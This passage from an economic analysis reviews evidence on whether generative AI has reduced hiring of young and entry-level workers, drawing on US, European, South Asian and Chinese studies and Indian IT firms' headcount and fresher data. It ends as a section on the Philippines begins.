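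Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The widely quoted 19% gap comes from comparing these two changes. If employment in both groups started at 100, it ended at 89 in the more exposed group and 110 in the less exposed group, and 89 is 19% below 110. Nearly half of the gap is therefore growth in less exposed jobs. If some young people who would have become programmers took sales jobs instead, they lowered employment in the more exposed group and raised it in the less exposed group, so the gap overstates how many went without work.

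Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the change came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and that dismissals did not rise much. Base pay hardly changed. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it mostly to assist them.

The authors call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for the education that occupations require, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Earlier versions of the study led with estimates that controlled for each firm's own ups and downs, which put the gap at 13% and later at 16%. After the researchers improved how they match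 job titles to occupations, those estimates proved more sensitive than the simple comparison, which they now present first.

Two facts still suggest that AI had an effect. The gap widened from 15% in data to July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. By November 2022, the exposed occupations had already fallen back to about their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so a correction of pandemic over-hiring can't easily explain what followed.

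A working paper from the US Census Bureau, *You're (not) Hired*, finds a similar pattern in government records that link employers to their employees. In the most exposed fifth of industries, counted state by state, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Hiring began to fall immediately. Few employers could have reorganised their offices around a chatbot within weeks, so some of that first drop probably came from interest rates, or from managers who left posts unfilled while they waited to see what the technology would do.

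Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested how unusual the pattern is by applying the same classification of industries to earlier recessions. They measured how much more the ratio of exposed to other employment fell among workers aged 22 to 24 than among those aged 35 to 44. This gap was about 16% for the period to the end of 2025, and between 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, before employers had generative AI. A gap of this size is therefore not by itself evidence that AI is the cause.

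In the earlier episodes, after 2001 and 2008, employment in the exposed industries fell for both age groups, but this time it held steady or grew a little for the older group. That is consistent with a technology that replaces beginners, but also with a mild slowdown in which firms kept all their existing workers. Meng and Chen also found a gap of about 12% in a second source, the government's monthly household survey, but it shrank to 2% when they weighted every combination of occupation, state and month equally.

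Meng and Chen's work also complicates the distinction between layoffs and fewer hires. Someone who starts a job in January and leaves in March counts as one hire and one departure in the full record, but never appears on the employer's list at the end of a quarter. Depending on whether researchers include such people, the same fall in headcount can look more like weak recruitment or people leaving sooner. Meng and Chen conclude that aggregate data can't show which of the two caused the fall.

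Job advertisements offer a third kind of evidence, and Lightcast, a firm that gathers online vacancies, has the largest collection. Liu, Wang and Yu used 285 million American advertisements to compare occupations with similar exposure to generative AI but different vulnerability to replacement. Postings for the more vulnerable occupations fell by 12% on average, and by more for entry-level and administrative jobs. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, by Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, used 368 million advertisements and also found a fall in the most exposed occupations, of about 8.6%. But it found that the split between junior and senior posts did not change after ChatGPT's release, and that the gap between them had opened in 2021 and 2022.

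The American studies largely agree that advertising and hiring have weakened in exposed work, but disagree about whether AI is the reason that beginners fare worse. Part of the difficulty is that a job's tasks can change while its title stays the same. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used an AI model to list the tasks in each of 9.4 million American job advertisements. From the third quarter of 2023, the average exposure of advertised work fell. About half of the fall came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs, and about two fifths from firms rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. Both changes mattered for junior posts. Studies that give each occupation a fixed exposure score cannot detect the rewriting.

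### Denmark and France

European results look milder. Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 highly exposed Danish occupations in which many workers used chatbots. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) summarises their findings: users reported new tasks and divided their time differently, but these changes had not yet affected their earnings or hours. Meng and Chen describe a later Danish paper by the same pair that found no decline in early-career employment specific to workplaces that adopted AI.

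Studies that compare workplaces with and without AI have an advantage over comparisons of occupations, because researchers can see who uses the technology. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, and this can distort the comparison. If thriving firms adopt first, their growth hides any jobs that AI replaces. If non-adopters hire less because they expect to adopt AI soon, the two groups look alike even though AI has affected both. American evidence of this kind is mixed. Meng and Chen cite one study in which firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, and another that associates the coding assistant Copilot with more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

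The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. French research on permanent contracts that Meng and Chen cite may explain how hiring could fall without a visible drop in headcount. Young workers in highly exposed jobs were less likely to get a contract, but employers also ended fewer of their contracts. Labour law can produce the same pattern without AI, and Swedish researchers treat Sweden's legal protection for longer-serving staff as a rival explanation for the gap between younger and older workers.

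Use of generative AI was also low in Europe. Henseke analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, most of them in the first half of 2024. Only 12% had used generative AI in their jobs, and there was no detectable effect on the tasks that workers reported gaining or losing. Most of the interviews are now about two and a half years old, which is a long time in this field, so the results mainly show how little had changed by then.

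### Job advertisements in 84 countries

AMRO's *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026) makes the widest comparison between richer and poorer countries, using the same kind of data and design as the American posting studies. The paper is by economists at the World Bank and at AMRO, a Singapore-based organisation that monitors East Asian economies. It covers 555 million Lightcast job advertisements from 84 countries, half of them high-income, from the start of 2021 to the middle of 2025. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* charts the paper's estimates of the effect of ChatGPT's release on job advertisements by income group.

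In the high-income countries, job advertisements for the occupations most vulnerable to replacement fell by 5.8% relative to other occupations, and the effect grew over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

The comparison controls for each occupation's sensitivity to monetary policy and its general exposure to AI, to isolate the effect of how easily software could replace the worker. An effect that strengthens over several years also fits improving software better than higher interest rates, whose effect should fade.

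One explanation for the small effect elsewhere is that firms in poorer countries have adopted less of the technology. Large and medium-sized firms matter most because they hire many people and train beginners. In the Bank's surveys, 42% of such firms in the United States used AI agents or automated processes with AI, compared with 14% across India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. Among small firms, the shares were 14% in the United States and 8% in the other six countries.

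The average for poorer countries is a bad guide to India or the Philippines, however. Among countries at the same income level, AMRO's paper links larger falls in job advertisements to greater use of generative AI, more years of schooling, better English and greater specialisation in exporting digital services. The last two are typical of outsourcing economies. Countries where few people speak English and few offices serve foreign clients pull the average towards zero, but they never had many of the jobs in question.

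Online advertisements also capture only some hiring. A kiosk owner in Lagos who wants an assistant asks around, and a call centre may hire fifty people through one advertisement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that generative AI may lead employers to post more vacancies that they have little intention of filling. The World Bank warns that the data do not fully represent poorer countries and that the effects may grow as adoption spreads. The series ends in mid-2025, before companies began putting voice agents on their phone lines in 2026.

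### South Asia's white-collar jobs

The detailed evidence on a poorer region comes from the World Bank's study of South Asia, published in October 2025. The study uses 28 million Lightcast job advertisements from August 2020 to February 2025, covering six countries, with the vast majority from India. It scores each occupation with the same exposure and complementarity indices that the IMF uses, and estimates the equation given above. Advertisements for exposed occupations dropped relative to the others soon after November 2022. The drop came from the jobs in which people are easiest to replace, such as software developers, call-centre agents, accountants and proofreaders. Advertisements for lawyers, teachers and architects, whose work is also exposed, followed much the same trend as those for unexposed jobs.

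The table gives the main estimates. In the third row, "more exposed" and "less exposed" mean occupations at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure.

| Advertisements compared | Relative change after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| Call-centre agents against machine operators | −24% |
| Entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's against those as exposed as an electrician's | −21% |
| More exposed against less exposed jobs that require only secondary schooling | −24% |
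| Business services (IT, software and back-office work) against all other jobs | −35% |
| Exposed jobs that require a degree | No change |
| Exposed senior jobs | No change |

Of the evidence from poorer countries, these figures come closest to supporting the second premise. They cover the relevant occupations and show losses among beginners and school-leavers but not among experienced people. For several reasons, though, they are weaker evidence than they seem.

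Job advertisements in South Asia grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to generative AI. Between 2020 and 2025, advertisements roughly quadrupled in the least exposed occupations and grew at about half that rate in the most exposed. The gap widened after ChatGPT's release, with advertisements growing by 41% on average in the exposed occupations where people are easiest to replace, and by 96% in the least exposed. Employers were still advertising more of the exposed jobs than before, but the increase was smaller than the trend in other occupations would suggest. Some of the growth may come from Lightcast collecting advertisements from more websites each year.

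The study calls the release of ChatGPT a clearly exogenous shock, meaning that its cause had nothing to do with South Asian hiring. That is true, but other things changed at the same time. The study's equation compares occupations month by month and doesn't control for interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom in software. American and European clients facing higher borrowing costs would have postponed software projects, which would have reduced advertisements for developers in Pune whether or not AI could write code. The drop began almost at once, which fits this explanation better than replacement by ChatGPT, which was only a few weeks old.

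The paper on 84 countries accounts for monetary policy and finds almost no effect in poorer countries as a whole. Part of the South Asian gap is therefore probably due to a slowdown in global demand for software, and part to the region's English-speaking export industry, where AI could plausibly have a larger effect. The published estimates don't show how much of the 24% is due to each.

Copestake and colleagues, whose work the World Bank reviews, studied Indian firms between 2010 and 2019, before ChatGPT and before interest rates rose. As AI became available, firms whose existing mix of jobs made them more exposed to it cut their non-AI hiring and offered lower pay. So Indian firms have cut hiring in response to AI at a time when rising interest rates could not have been the cause. But the AI of that period was machine learning for prediction and classification, which did much less of a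 beginner's office work than today's models do, so the size of that response is a poor guide to the present one.

Professionals account for 51% of the advertisements but under 6% of South Asian workers, while farm workers account for almost none of the advertisements but 36% of workers. The results therefore apply to the urban, white-collar minority. The argument here is about that group, and its share of income is larger than its share of jobs. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* reports that about 22% of jobs in the region are exposed to AI, but they bring in 42% of wages. The label "entry-level" is also broad, because the study's lowest category covers zero to five years of experience and so combines people new to work with programmers who have already changed jobs.

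### Was the work automated or moved?

This year's *World Development Report* gives a much smaller estimate for South Asia. In a sample of 196,202 firms, job advertisements fell by 1.6% after ChatGPT's release. According to the note to the chart, this figure compares higher with lower exposure to AI, like the other estimates, although the text presents it as a general slowdown in hiring. The same chapter also repeats an estimate that monthly advertisements fell by about 20% for the most exposed white-collar occupations with ready substitutes.

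Both figures can be correct because the larger one covers only the worst-affected occupations, while the smaller one averages over firms that advertise all kinds of jobs. If one in twelve advertisements at a typical exposed firm is for a call-centre agent or something similar, a 20% fall in those advertisements lowers the firm's total by about 1.7%. The smaller figure is a better guide to the region's labour market as a whole, but the larger one is more relevant to a 22-year-old applying to call centres.

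The World Bank also used the firm-level data to compare firms by their foreign connections. It divided them into local offices of multinationals with headquarters outside the region, South Asian suppliers that already had foreign customers before ChatGPT, and local firms with no foreign connections. Globally connected firms cut their job advertisements more than local firms did. The Bank attributes this to the ease with which a multinational can shift an automated task from one country to another. Local firms have also been slower to adopt AI.

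But the absence of a job advertisement in Bangalore doesn't show why a multinational didn't hire there. The company may have automated the task in its Indian office, moved it to software in Texas, or given it to an American employee who now has time to do it with a good AI model. India gains in the first case, because the office there produces the same output with fewer people, but in the other two the work has left the country. The South Asian study makes the same distinction between domestic firms automating for themselves and foreign firms bypassing the region.

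India's exports of technology services kept growing rapidly into 2025 while hiring slowed. If clients had been taking work home on a large scale, exports should have stalled, so Indian firms were more likely selling more with fewer new recruits. Exports could still slow, because outsourcing contracts often last several years and clients may wait until renewal to move the work. In American data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found for young workers broadly remains after accounting for outsourcing, so American beginners don't seem to be losing out simply because employers sent their jobs to India.

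In South Asia, posted wages in business services fell by 8% relative to other jobs after ChatGPT's release, whereas pay has hardly changed in the American payroll data. Only 16% of the advertisements state a salary, and the employers that do may differ from the rest. If the finding is right, some South Asian firms are adjusting partly by offering lower pay, which would keep some beginners in work. Counts of vacancies would then understate what young workers have lost.

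Meanwhile, the share of South Asian job advertisements that ask for AI skills rose from 2.9% in January 2023 to 6.5% in March 2025, and reached 12% in business services. Advertised pay for these jobs is 28% higher than for comparable ones, but they seldom suit people who would otherwise have taken jobs answering phones. The study cannot count new occupations that AI may create later.

### China and the longer trend

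China is a second case from outside the rich world. The World Bank cites a study of Chinese online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 that found generative AI displacing workers. Entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and highly educated workers were the worst affected, particularly in the larger and richer cities. China sells far fewer call-centre and back-office services to English-speaking clients, so American companies bringing work home can't be the main cause of the fall in hiring there. The study has the same limits as other evidence from advertisements, and it covers years when China also had a property slump and a weak job market for graduates.

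The Bank also compares the growth of different sectors, with more encouraging results. In low- and middle-income countries, the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment, while the share of the least exposed sectors, including farming, fell by about four percentage points over a decade. This comparison does not test whether AI reduces hiring, because the figures cover 2012 to 2023 and at most one of those years came after ChatGPT's release. The figures mostly reflect people leaving farms for shops, schools and offices, as people in growing economies have done for generations.

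The chart matters for judging the South Asian estimates because office work was growing before generative AI arrived. A country could therefore miss out on many future office jobs even while its total number of office jobs kept rising.

### Freelancers on online platforms

Some young people in poorer countries sell services directly to foreigners instead of working for an employer. On a freelance platform, a website that matches buyers with individual sellers, a shop owner in London can pay someone in Dhaka to translate a leaflet. The World Bank describes such work as a significant source of employment for mid-skilled young South Asians, but its job-advertisement data don't cover it.

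AI affected online freelancers quickly. Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 and compared highly exposed occupations with others before and after ChatGPT and similar tools appeared. According to the Bank's research review, freelancers in the exposed occupations got less work and earned less, and the best performers suffered disproportionately. Wang and colleagues cite several other studies that generally found lower demand or earnings in freelance tasks that are easy to automate, such as writing and translation.

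A rapid effect is more plausible for freelancers than for company employees, because a shop owner who tries a chatbot can stop buying translations the next day, without ending a contract or reorganising an office. For the same reason, the finding doesn't carry over directly to call centres, where a client needs months to connect software to its accounts and test it. The losses among top-performing freelancers also differ from the pattern in company payrolls, where experience has so far protected workers. Experience inside a firm includes knowing its customers, its old code and whom to call, which a freelancer's good ratings don't reflect.

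Studies that compare exposed and unexposed freelancers can understate the harm to exposed workers. A translator who loses customers may start selling data entry or web design on the same site, which increases competition and lowers earnings in those fields, so the gap between the two groups narrows. The results also describe whole occupations, so they apply to the translator in Dhaka only if buyers treat her like translators elsewhere.

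Freelancing, like selling phone credit, offers no training or career progression, so the translator mostly loses income. Her loss is also hard to detect because no Bangladeshi employer has laid her off or withdrawn a vacancy, and she still counts as employed if she gets even one small order a week.

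## India: software services firms and the hiring of new graduates

Freelancers' losses are hard to count, but India's big software services firms publish their headcounts every three months, so they offer a better test of whether AI has reduced the hiring of beginners. The five largest, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, Wipro, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra, employed about 1.55 million people at the end of September 2026.

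India's software services firms organise their teams as pyramids, with many juniors, fewer mid-level staff and few seniors, and bill clients by headcount.

### How the pyramid makes money

In a hypothetical team of 100, 60 juniors cost the firm 1 each per month, 30 mid-level staff cost 2 each and 10 seniors cost 4 each, for a total of 160. If the client pays 2 a month per person regardless of rank, the firm collects 200 and keeps 40. Replacing ten mid-level staff with juniors would save the firm another 10 without changing the client's bill. Real contracts may charge more for senior people, which reduces the gain. Even so, in TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief lists "pyramid optimization" among the company's ways of controlling costs.

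The pyramid keeps its shape only if the firm grows or experienced people leave. Suppose 20 of the 60 juniors are promoted, nobody resigns and no new work arrives. The team then has 40 juniors, 50 mid-level staff and 10 seniors, its cost rises to 180, and the profit halves to 20. The firm has no room for new juniors unless the client agrees to pay for a bigger team. Slow growth can therefore stop firms from hiring freshers even if AI does none of their work.

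Freshers also cost firms money before they bring in any revenue. According to Policy Circle's *IT hiring slowdown signals structural reset*, training can take up to nine months before a client pays for them. Business Today puts the pay of 10,000 freshers at about 4 billion rupees, or 400,000 rupees (roughly $4,200) each. If that is a year's pay, nine months of it is 300,000 rupees per fresher, plus the cost of training. Firms used to accept this cost because it gave them a "bench" of trained people without a project, who could start on a large contract as soon as a client signed it. When few clients are signing, firms pay the people on the bench without being able to bill for their work.

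AI first affects the testing, routine support and simple coding done by the most junior staff. TCS told investors in July that 70 AI agents now monitor a large retailer's IT systems, which people used to do most of the work of monitoring, and that the retailer has 80% fewer incidents. For a UK retailer, TCS used agents to write specifications and code and run tests, which cut software release time by about 40%, according to TCS's *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026). TCS chose these examples to impress investors, and it did not say how many people worked on either project before and after it introduced the agents.

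How much of the saving from generative AI a firm keeps depends on the contract. If the client pays by headcount, software that halves the work also halves the bill, so the firm has little reason to adopt it quickly. If the client pays a fixed price, the firm keeps the saving until the client asks for a discount at renewal. Policy Circle describes clients pushing for contracts based on results, and firms protecting their margins with "tighter pyramids", which means fewer junior staff per project.

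### Headcounts and fresher intake

The five firms' combined workforce grew by more than 12,700 in the financial year to March 2025 and shrank by 6,981 in the following year, by Policy Circle's count. TCS shrank by 23,460 in that second year, so the other four together grew by about 16,500.

Hiring then recovered. IT companies added 16,055 employees from April to September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The 2026 total may be a few thousand too low because it appears to count 1,928 new staff at Tech Mahindra in the September quarter, while Business Standard's *Tech Mahindra Q2 profit rises 32.7%* (2026) gives 5,446. The larger number fits better with the headcount of 147,623 that Tech Mahindra (2026) reported for March.

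The figures for the latest quarter come from each company's results, as reported by Dhruvaraj (*TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026), EconoTimes (*Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*, 2026), IANS (*HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters*, 2026) and, for Wipro, the Telugu-language Andhrajyothy (*స్వల్పంగా తగ్గిన విప్రో లాభం*, 2026).

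| Company | Staff, June 2026 | Staff, September 2026 | Freshers who joined, April to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 593,798 | 598,056 | about 24,000 |
| Infosys | 328,062 | 332,542 | more than 10,000 |
| Wipro | 243,044 | 236,328 | about 1,000 |
| HCLTech | 223,889 | 230,339 | 7,192 |
| Tech Mahindra | 146,760 | 152,206 | no figure |

The Infosys entry is based on its chief executive's statement that the company had completed more than half of its target of 20,000 graduate hires for the year. Business Standard reports 8,000 for the half-year, but that appears to be the number for the September quarter alone.

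Business Today reports that TCS hired more than 40,000 freshers in each of the past three years, and TelecomTalk quotes the company's head of human resources as saying it hired 44,000 last year. TCS made 25,000 campus offers for the current year. In April the head of human resources said the company was still on track to hire about 40,000 a year, but in October he said campus hiring for the year was nearly finished. If TCS stops at about 25,000, its intake will be 43% lower than last year's. Infosys has kept its target at 20,000 for two years running, but it hired somewhat more slowly this half-year than in the same months of 2025, when it reported hiring over 12,000. Wipro hired about 7,500 freshers last year and hopes to match that by March, which would require 6,500 to join in six months.

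The share of hiring that goes to freshers is harder to establish. By a rough calculation, they made up about 45% of gross hires at TCS and about 40% at both Infosys and HCLTech. About 13.3% of TCS's staff resign in a year, or roughly 39,000 in six months. The company replaced them and grew by 13,537, so it must have hired about 53,000 people, of whom 24,000 were freshers. These shares would be somewhat lower if the firms also had to replace people they dismissed. Business Standard cites an estimate by the research firm UnearthInsight that freshers made up 60 to 65% of net additions at the five firms, but freshers aren't a part of net additions, which subtract the employees who leave. TCS alone hired half as many freshers again as the net increase at all five companies.

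Some graduates who receive offers also report long delays before they can start work. A student told Business Today that Wipro offered him a post in May 2025 with an August start, then delayed the start by seven months, citing "business requirements". More than 200 Wipro recruits complained of similar delays, and nearly 1,000 candidates were waiting for joining letters from Tech Mahindra. Harpreet Singh Saluja, president of an IT workers' union in Pune, argues that firms announce hiring targets early in the year to reassure investors, and that some of the jobs never appear. Many of the students wait rather than look elsewhere, as do the graduates waiting for call-centre jobs.

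Xpheno, a technology staffing firm, estimates that the IT sector as a whole hired 600,000 freshers in the year to March 2022 and about 120,000 in the year to March 2025. Deccan Herald compares the second figure with the roughly 900,000 engineers who graduate each year, 230,000 of them in computer science.

### The cuts among experienced staff

Experienced staff in India were often no safer than beginners, although we would expect them to be safer if AI mainly replaced beginners. TCS announced in July 2025 that it would lay off about 2% of its workforce, and in the next quarter its headcount fell from 613,069 to 593,314, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*. Many reports describe all of the nearly 20,000 as layoffs, but the company says it released about 6,000 people, mostly mid-level and senior, after it failed to find them other work, according to People Matters' *TCS Q2*.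 At present rates of resignation about 20,000 people leave TCS in an ordinary quarter, so it could have shrunk by that many by dismissing 6,000 and not filling 14,000 other posts. By December more than 12,000 mid-level and senior managers had gone, according to a Times of India report cited in People Matters' *TCS to Wipro*.

TCS was not an isolated case. Neeti Sharma, who runs the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs now outnumber replacement hires, particularly among people with five to 12 years' experience in maintaining applications, manual testing and technical support. She attributes this to AI taking over routine work. AI may well be reducing jobs in Indian IT, but for mid-level staff as well as juniors. One possible reason is that mid-level staff in these firms spend much of their time allocating and checking juniors' work, and cost at least twice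 as much to employ.

In June 2026 Xpheno counted 44% fewer entry-level openings than a year earlier, but 67% fewer senior ones, which is even harder to reconcile with the argument that beginners are hit hardest. The South Asian job advertisements discussed earlier showed no change for senior jobs exposed to AI, though that data ended in February 2025.

Vacancy counts are a poor guide to fresher hiring, however. Xpheno found about 10,000 entry-level openings in the whole tech sector that June, according to Outlook Business, but about 14,000 graduates started at TCS alone in the three months to the end of June. Large firms recruit freshers on campus, months ahead and in batches, so most of those jobs never appear as vacancies. The 67% fall in senior openings probably better reflects the market for experienced people, who apply for advertised posts. That fall makes it hard to claim that only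 beginners are losing out, though it doesn't show that freshers are doing better than their seniors.

### Explanations other than AI

Indian IT firms hired an abnormally large number of new graduates in 2021 and 2022, because clients rushed to move their business online during the pandemic and the firms recruited as if that demand would last. Fresher hiring has fallen by 80% from that peak. Careernet, another recruitment company, puts direct campus hiring 30 to 35% below historical levels, which is a fairer measure of the loss. Most of the fall from the peak also happened by March 2025, when AI could help programmers but could seldom finish a task alone. Over-hiring can't explain the whole decline, since four years is a long time to absorb a surplus, and a firm that was only doing that would have had little reason to cut its intake again in 2026. It may explain some of the layoffs of mid-level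 staff, because the recruits of 2021 and 2022 are now reaching five years' experience.

**Weak demand.** TCS's revenue fell by 2.4% in the year to March 2026, excluding exchange-rate changes, and its headcount fell by 3.9%, so most of the staff cut matches the loss of business. Growth has since been slow at most of the five firms. In the September quarter, revenue grew from the previous quarter by 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, and was flat at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Infosys expects growth of 1 to 2% for the full year. Tech Mahindra is an exception, with revenue up 7.2% from a year earlier, excluding exchange-rate changes, according to Business Standard. TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, said clients had postponed projects because of wars and tariffs. Gaurav Vasu of UnearthInsight expects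 the five firms to add at most 30,000 to 40,000 people this year, which he considers still roughly in line with revenue growth.

Slow growth also explains a long-running decline in the share of young staff at Infosys. Until 2018 at least two-thirds of its staff were aged 30 or under. The share was 53% in March 2025 and 50.7% a year later, the lowest in 15 years. Most of that decline took place before AI could do much of a new graduate's work. In a company with a pyramid of staff, the share of young employees falls when juniors are promoted while growth slows.

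But AI can also cause some of what looks like weak demand. If AI lets a firm do a job with fewer people and the client gets a discount, the firm's revenue falls. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists AI-led pressure on prices alongside the uncertain economy. A headcount that tracks revenue is therefore weaker evidence against an effect of AI than Vasu suggests.

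In the June quarter, TCS's revenue was 3.2% higher than a year earlier and its headcount was 3.1% lower, so revenue per employee rose about 6.5%. At Infosys it rose only about 1.3% over the year to September. The TCS gain probably overstates the effect of AI, because the company had just removed thousands of managers and relies increasingly on subcontractors, who bring in revenue but are not included in the headcount. Falling prices, however, lower revenue per employee and hide some of the labour that AI saves.

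Indian firms send some staff to work at clients' offices in the United States, many on the H-1B visa for skilled workers. Kamal Karanth, Xpheno's co-founder, says uncertainty about the programme has led companies to withdraw vacancies. This can hardly explain much of the fall in fresher hiring. H-1B holders are about 1% of Tech Mahindra's workforce, and trainees are unlikely to be among the first people sent abroad. When travel becomes harder, a firm can also move more work to India, which would tend to raise hiring there. Infosys did a little of this, raising the offshore share of its work from 76.0% to 76.9% in the year to December 2025, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026). TCS used more subcontractors this autumn, but its finance chief said the rise covered India as well as other countries and was not entirely due to visa costs.

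A firm can postpone recruitment by giving more client work to staff who are between projects. This would raise utilisation, the percentage of staff time spent on client work. At Infosys, utilisation excluding trainees was 86.0% in December 2024, 85.1% in September 2025 according to the company's *Fact Sheet*, and 84.1% in December 2025. Infosys was therefore using its trained staff slightly less, whereas this explanation requires it to have used them more.

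Infosys's utilisation rate fell faster when trainees are included, from 83.4% in December 2024 to 80.0% in December 2025. If trainees do no billable work, they grew from about 3% of the workforce to about 5%. Infosys was therefore building up a larger reserve of beginners in 2025, while commentators were announcing the end of the bench. TCS told analysts in October that it too had invested in a bigger bench. Other companies may be keeping smaller benches, as Business Today reports, but Infosys and TCS, the two largest, are not good examples.

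Many foreign companies now run their own software and back-office centres in India, known as global capability centres, instead of buying the work from firms such as TCS. In Xpheno's June data, these centres had nearly 17,000 of the 93,000 openings in the tech sector, or 18%. Their openings had risen by 31% over the year, an increase of about 4,000, while openings at all other tech employers had fallen by about 23,000 and the sector's total had fallen by 17%. If every new post at a centre replaced one at a services firm, the shift could explain about a sixth of the loss elsewhere. Some of these posts will suit experienced people better than new graduates.

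Causes other than AI can account for most of the drop in graduate hiring between 2022 and 2025. The case that AI is reducing hiring is stronger for the period since then. TCS has cut its campus offers even though its revenue is growing again, and layoffs have been concentrated in testing, maintenance and support, the work that AI tools do best. But the recent evidence is mixed, because HCLTech hired nearly six times as many new graduates in the September quarter as in the one before. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, argues that young recruits remain valuable because they are more comfortable with AI tools. Sushovon Nayak, an analyst at the brokerage Anand Rathi, thinks some firms prefer people aged 30 to 40, who know the clients. Companies seem to be trying both approaches.

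### Will cheaper software bring more work?

Optimists reply that AI will make software so much cheaper that clients will order far more of it, so firms could need as many juniors as before. In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had similarly increased the use of coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using in more places. Krithivasan appears to hold a version of the optimists' view. He told reporters in July that he did not accept that "overall white-collar employment will go down", according to Outlook Business' *TCS CEO says AI won't kill white-collar jobs*.

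Whether it works for juniors depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which clients' purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If AI lets 30 juniors do the work of 60 in the invented team above, the team's cost falls from 160 to 130 (30 + 60 + 40). If the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls by about 19%. To employ 60 juniors again, the firm must sell twice as much work.

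For a change this large, the elasticity (ε) comes from the ratio of the quantities and the ratio of the prices:

new output ÷ old output = (old price ÷ new price)^ε

Here 2 = (160 ÷ 130)^ε, so ε = ln 2 ÷ ln(160 ÷ 130) ≈ 0.693 ÷ 0.208 ≈ 3.3. The table shows the results at lower values.

| Elasticity | Output (was 1) | Juniors (were 60) | Mid-level staff (were 30) | Seniors (were 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
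| 0 | 1.00 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 37 | 37 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| 3.3 | 2.00 | 60 | 60 | 20 |

The required elasticity of 3.3 is high because juniors make up 60% of the people but less than 40% of the cost, so halving their number doesn't cut the price by much. If the firm keeps half of the saving as profit, the price falls only to 145 and the elasticity has to be about 7. Firms do seem to be keeping some of it, since Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, reports that most of them maintained or raised their profit margins in the September quarter. If firms instead pass on the whole saving but the AI costs 10 for each project, the required elasticity is about 5.

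The closest thing to an estimate of the price elasticity of demand for these services comes from TCS. In July an analyst asked Krithivasan how far AI savings had reduced the company's revenue. He replied that TCS usually passes on savings of 10 to 15% when contracts are renewed, and that clients often respond by giving it more work, so that "the top line is not significantly impacted". If the price falls by 10 to 15% and the client's total spending stays the same, the elasticity is about 1.

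This estimate is one executive's impression, given to investors he had reason to reassure, and he said he couldn't quantify how much of the business had been through the process. It probably overstates the response of the whole market, because clients have been consolidating their suppliers and some of TCS's extra work may have come from a competitor, whose juniors then had less to do. Even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be well below 3.3.

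The threshold of 3.3 depends on the assumption that AI saves only junior labour. If AI halved the number of people needed at every level, the cost would fall from 160 to 80, and an elasticity of 1 would be enough to keep all 60 juniors. With a cost saving of 15%, passed on in full, and no change in clients' spending, the number of juniors would fall from 60 to about 42 if the whole saving came from junior labour. It would stay at 60 if the saving came in equal proportion from every level.

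In the first case the firm would also need more mid-level staff for the extra work. But Indian firms have been laying off mid-level staff, which suggests either that AI is saving labour above entry level too or that demand has barely grown. Only the first explanation is fairly good news for freshers.

TCS's accounts suggest that new AI work has so far done little more than replace older work. Its revenue from AI services grew by about $75 million in the June quarter, while total revenue, excluding exchange-rate changes, grew by only about $30 million, or 0.4%. Revenue from the rest of the business therefore fell by about $45 million, unless TCS was relabelling old projects as AI.

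The new work may also go to different people. Sharma puts growth in hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering at around 16% a year, while IT hiring as a whole has declined by 3%. In Infosys' *AI Day Transcript* (2026), a speaker described a future in which writing code "will not be the goal" and the job is to make AI work. In that future, new graduates who now start with small code changes would have to start with different work.

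## The Philippines: growing outsourcing employment and access to first jobs

India's largest software firms tell investors how many freshers they hire. In the Philippines, where most outsourcing work is customer service for foreign companies, trade associations publish the industry's headcount every year but not how many recruits were starting their first job. Headcount growth is not a reliable measure of first-time hiring, because headcount can rise in a year when most recruits already have experience, or when so few people leave that there are hardly any vacancies.

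### The case that AI has not cost jobs

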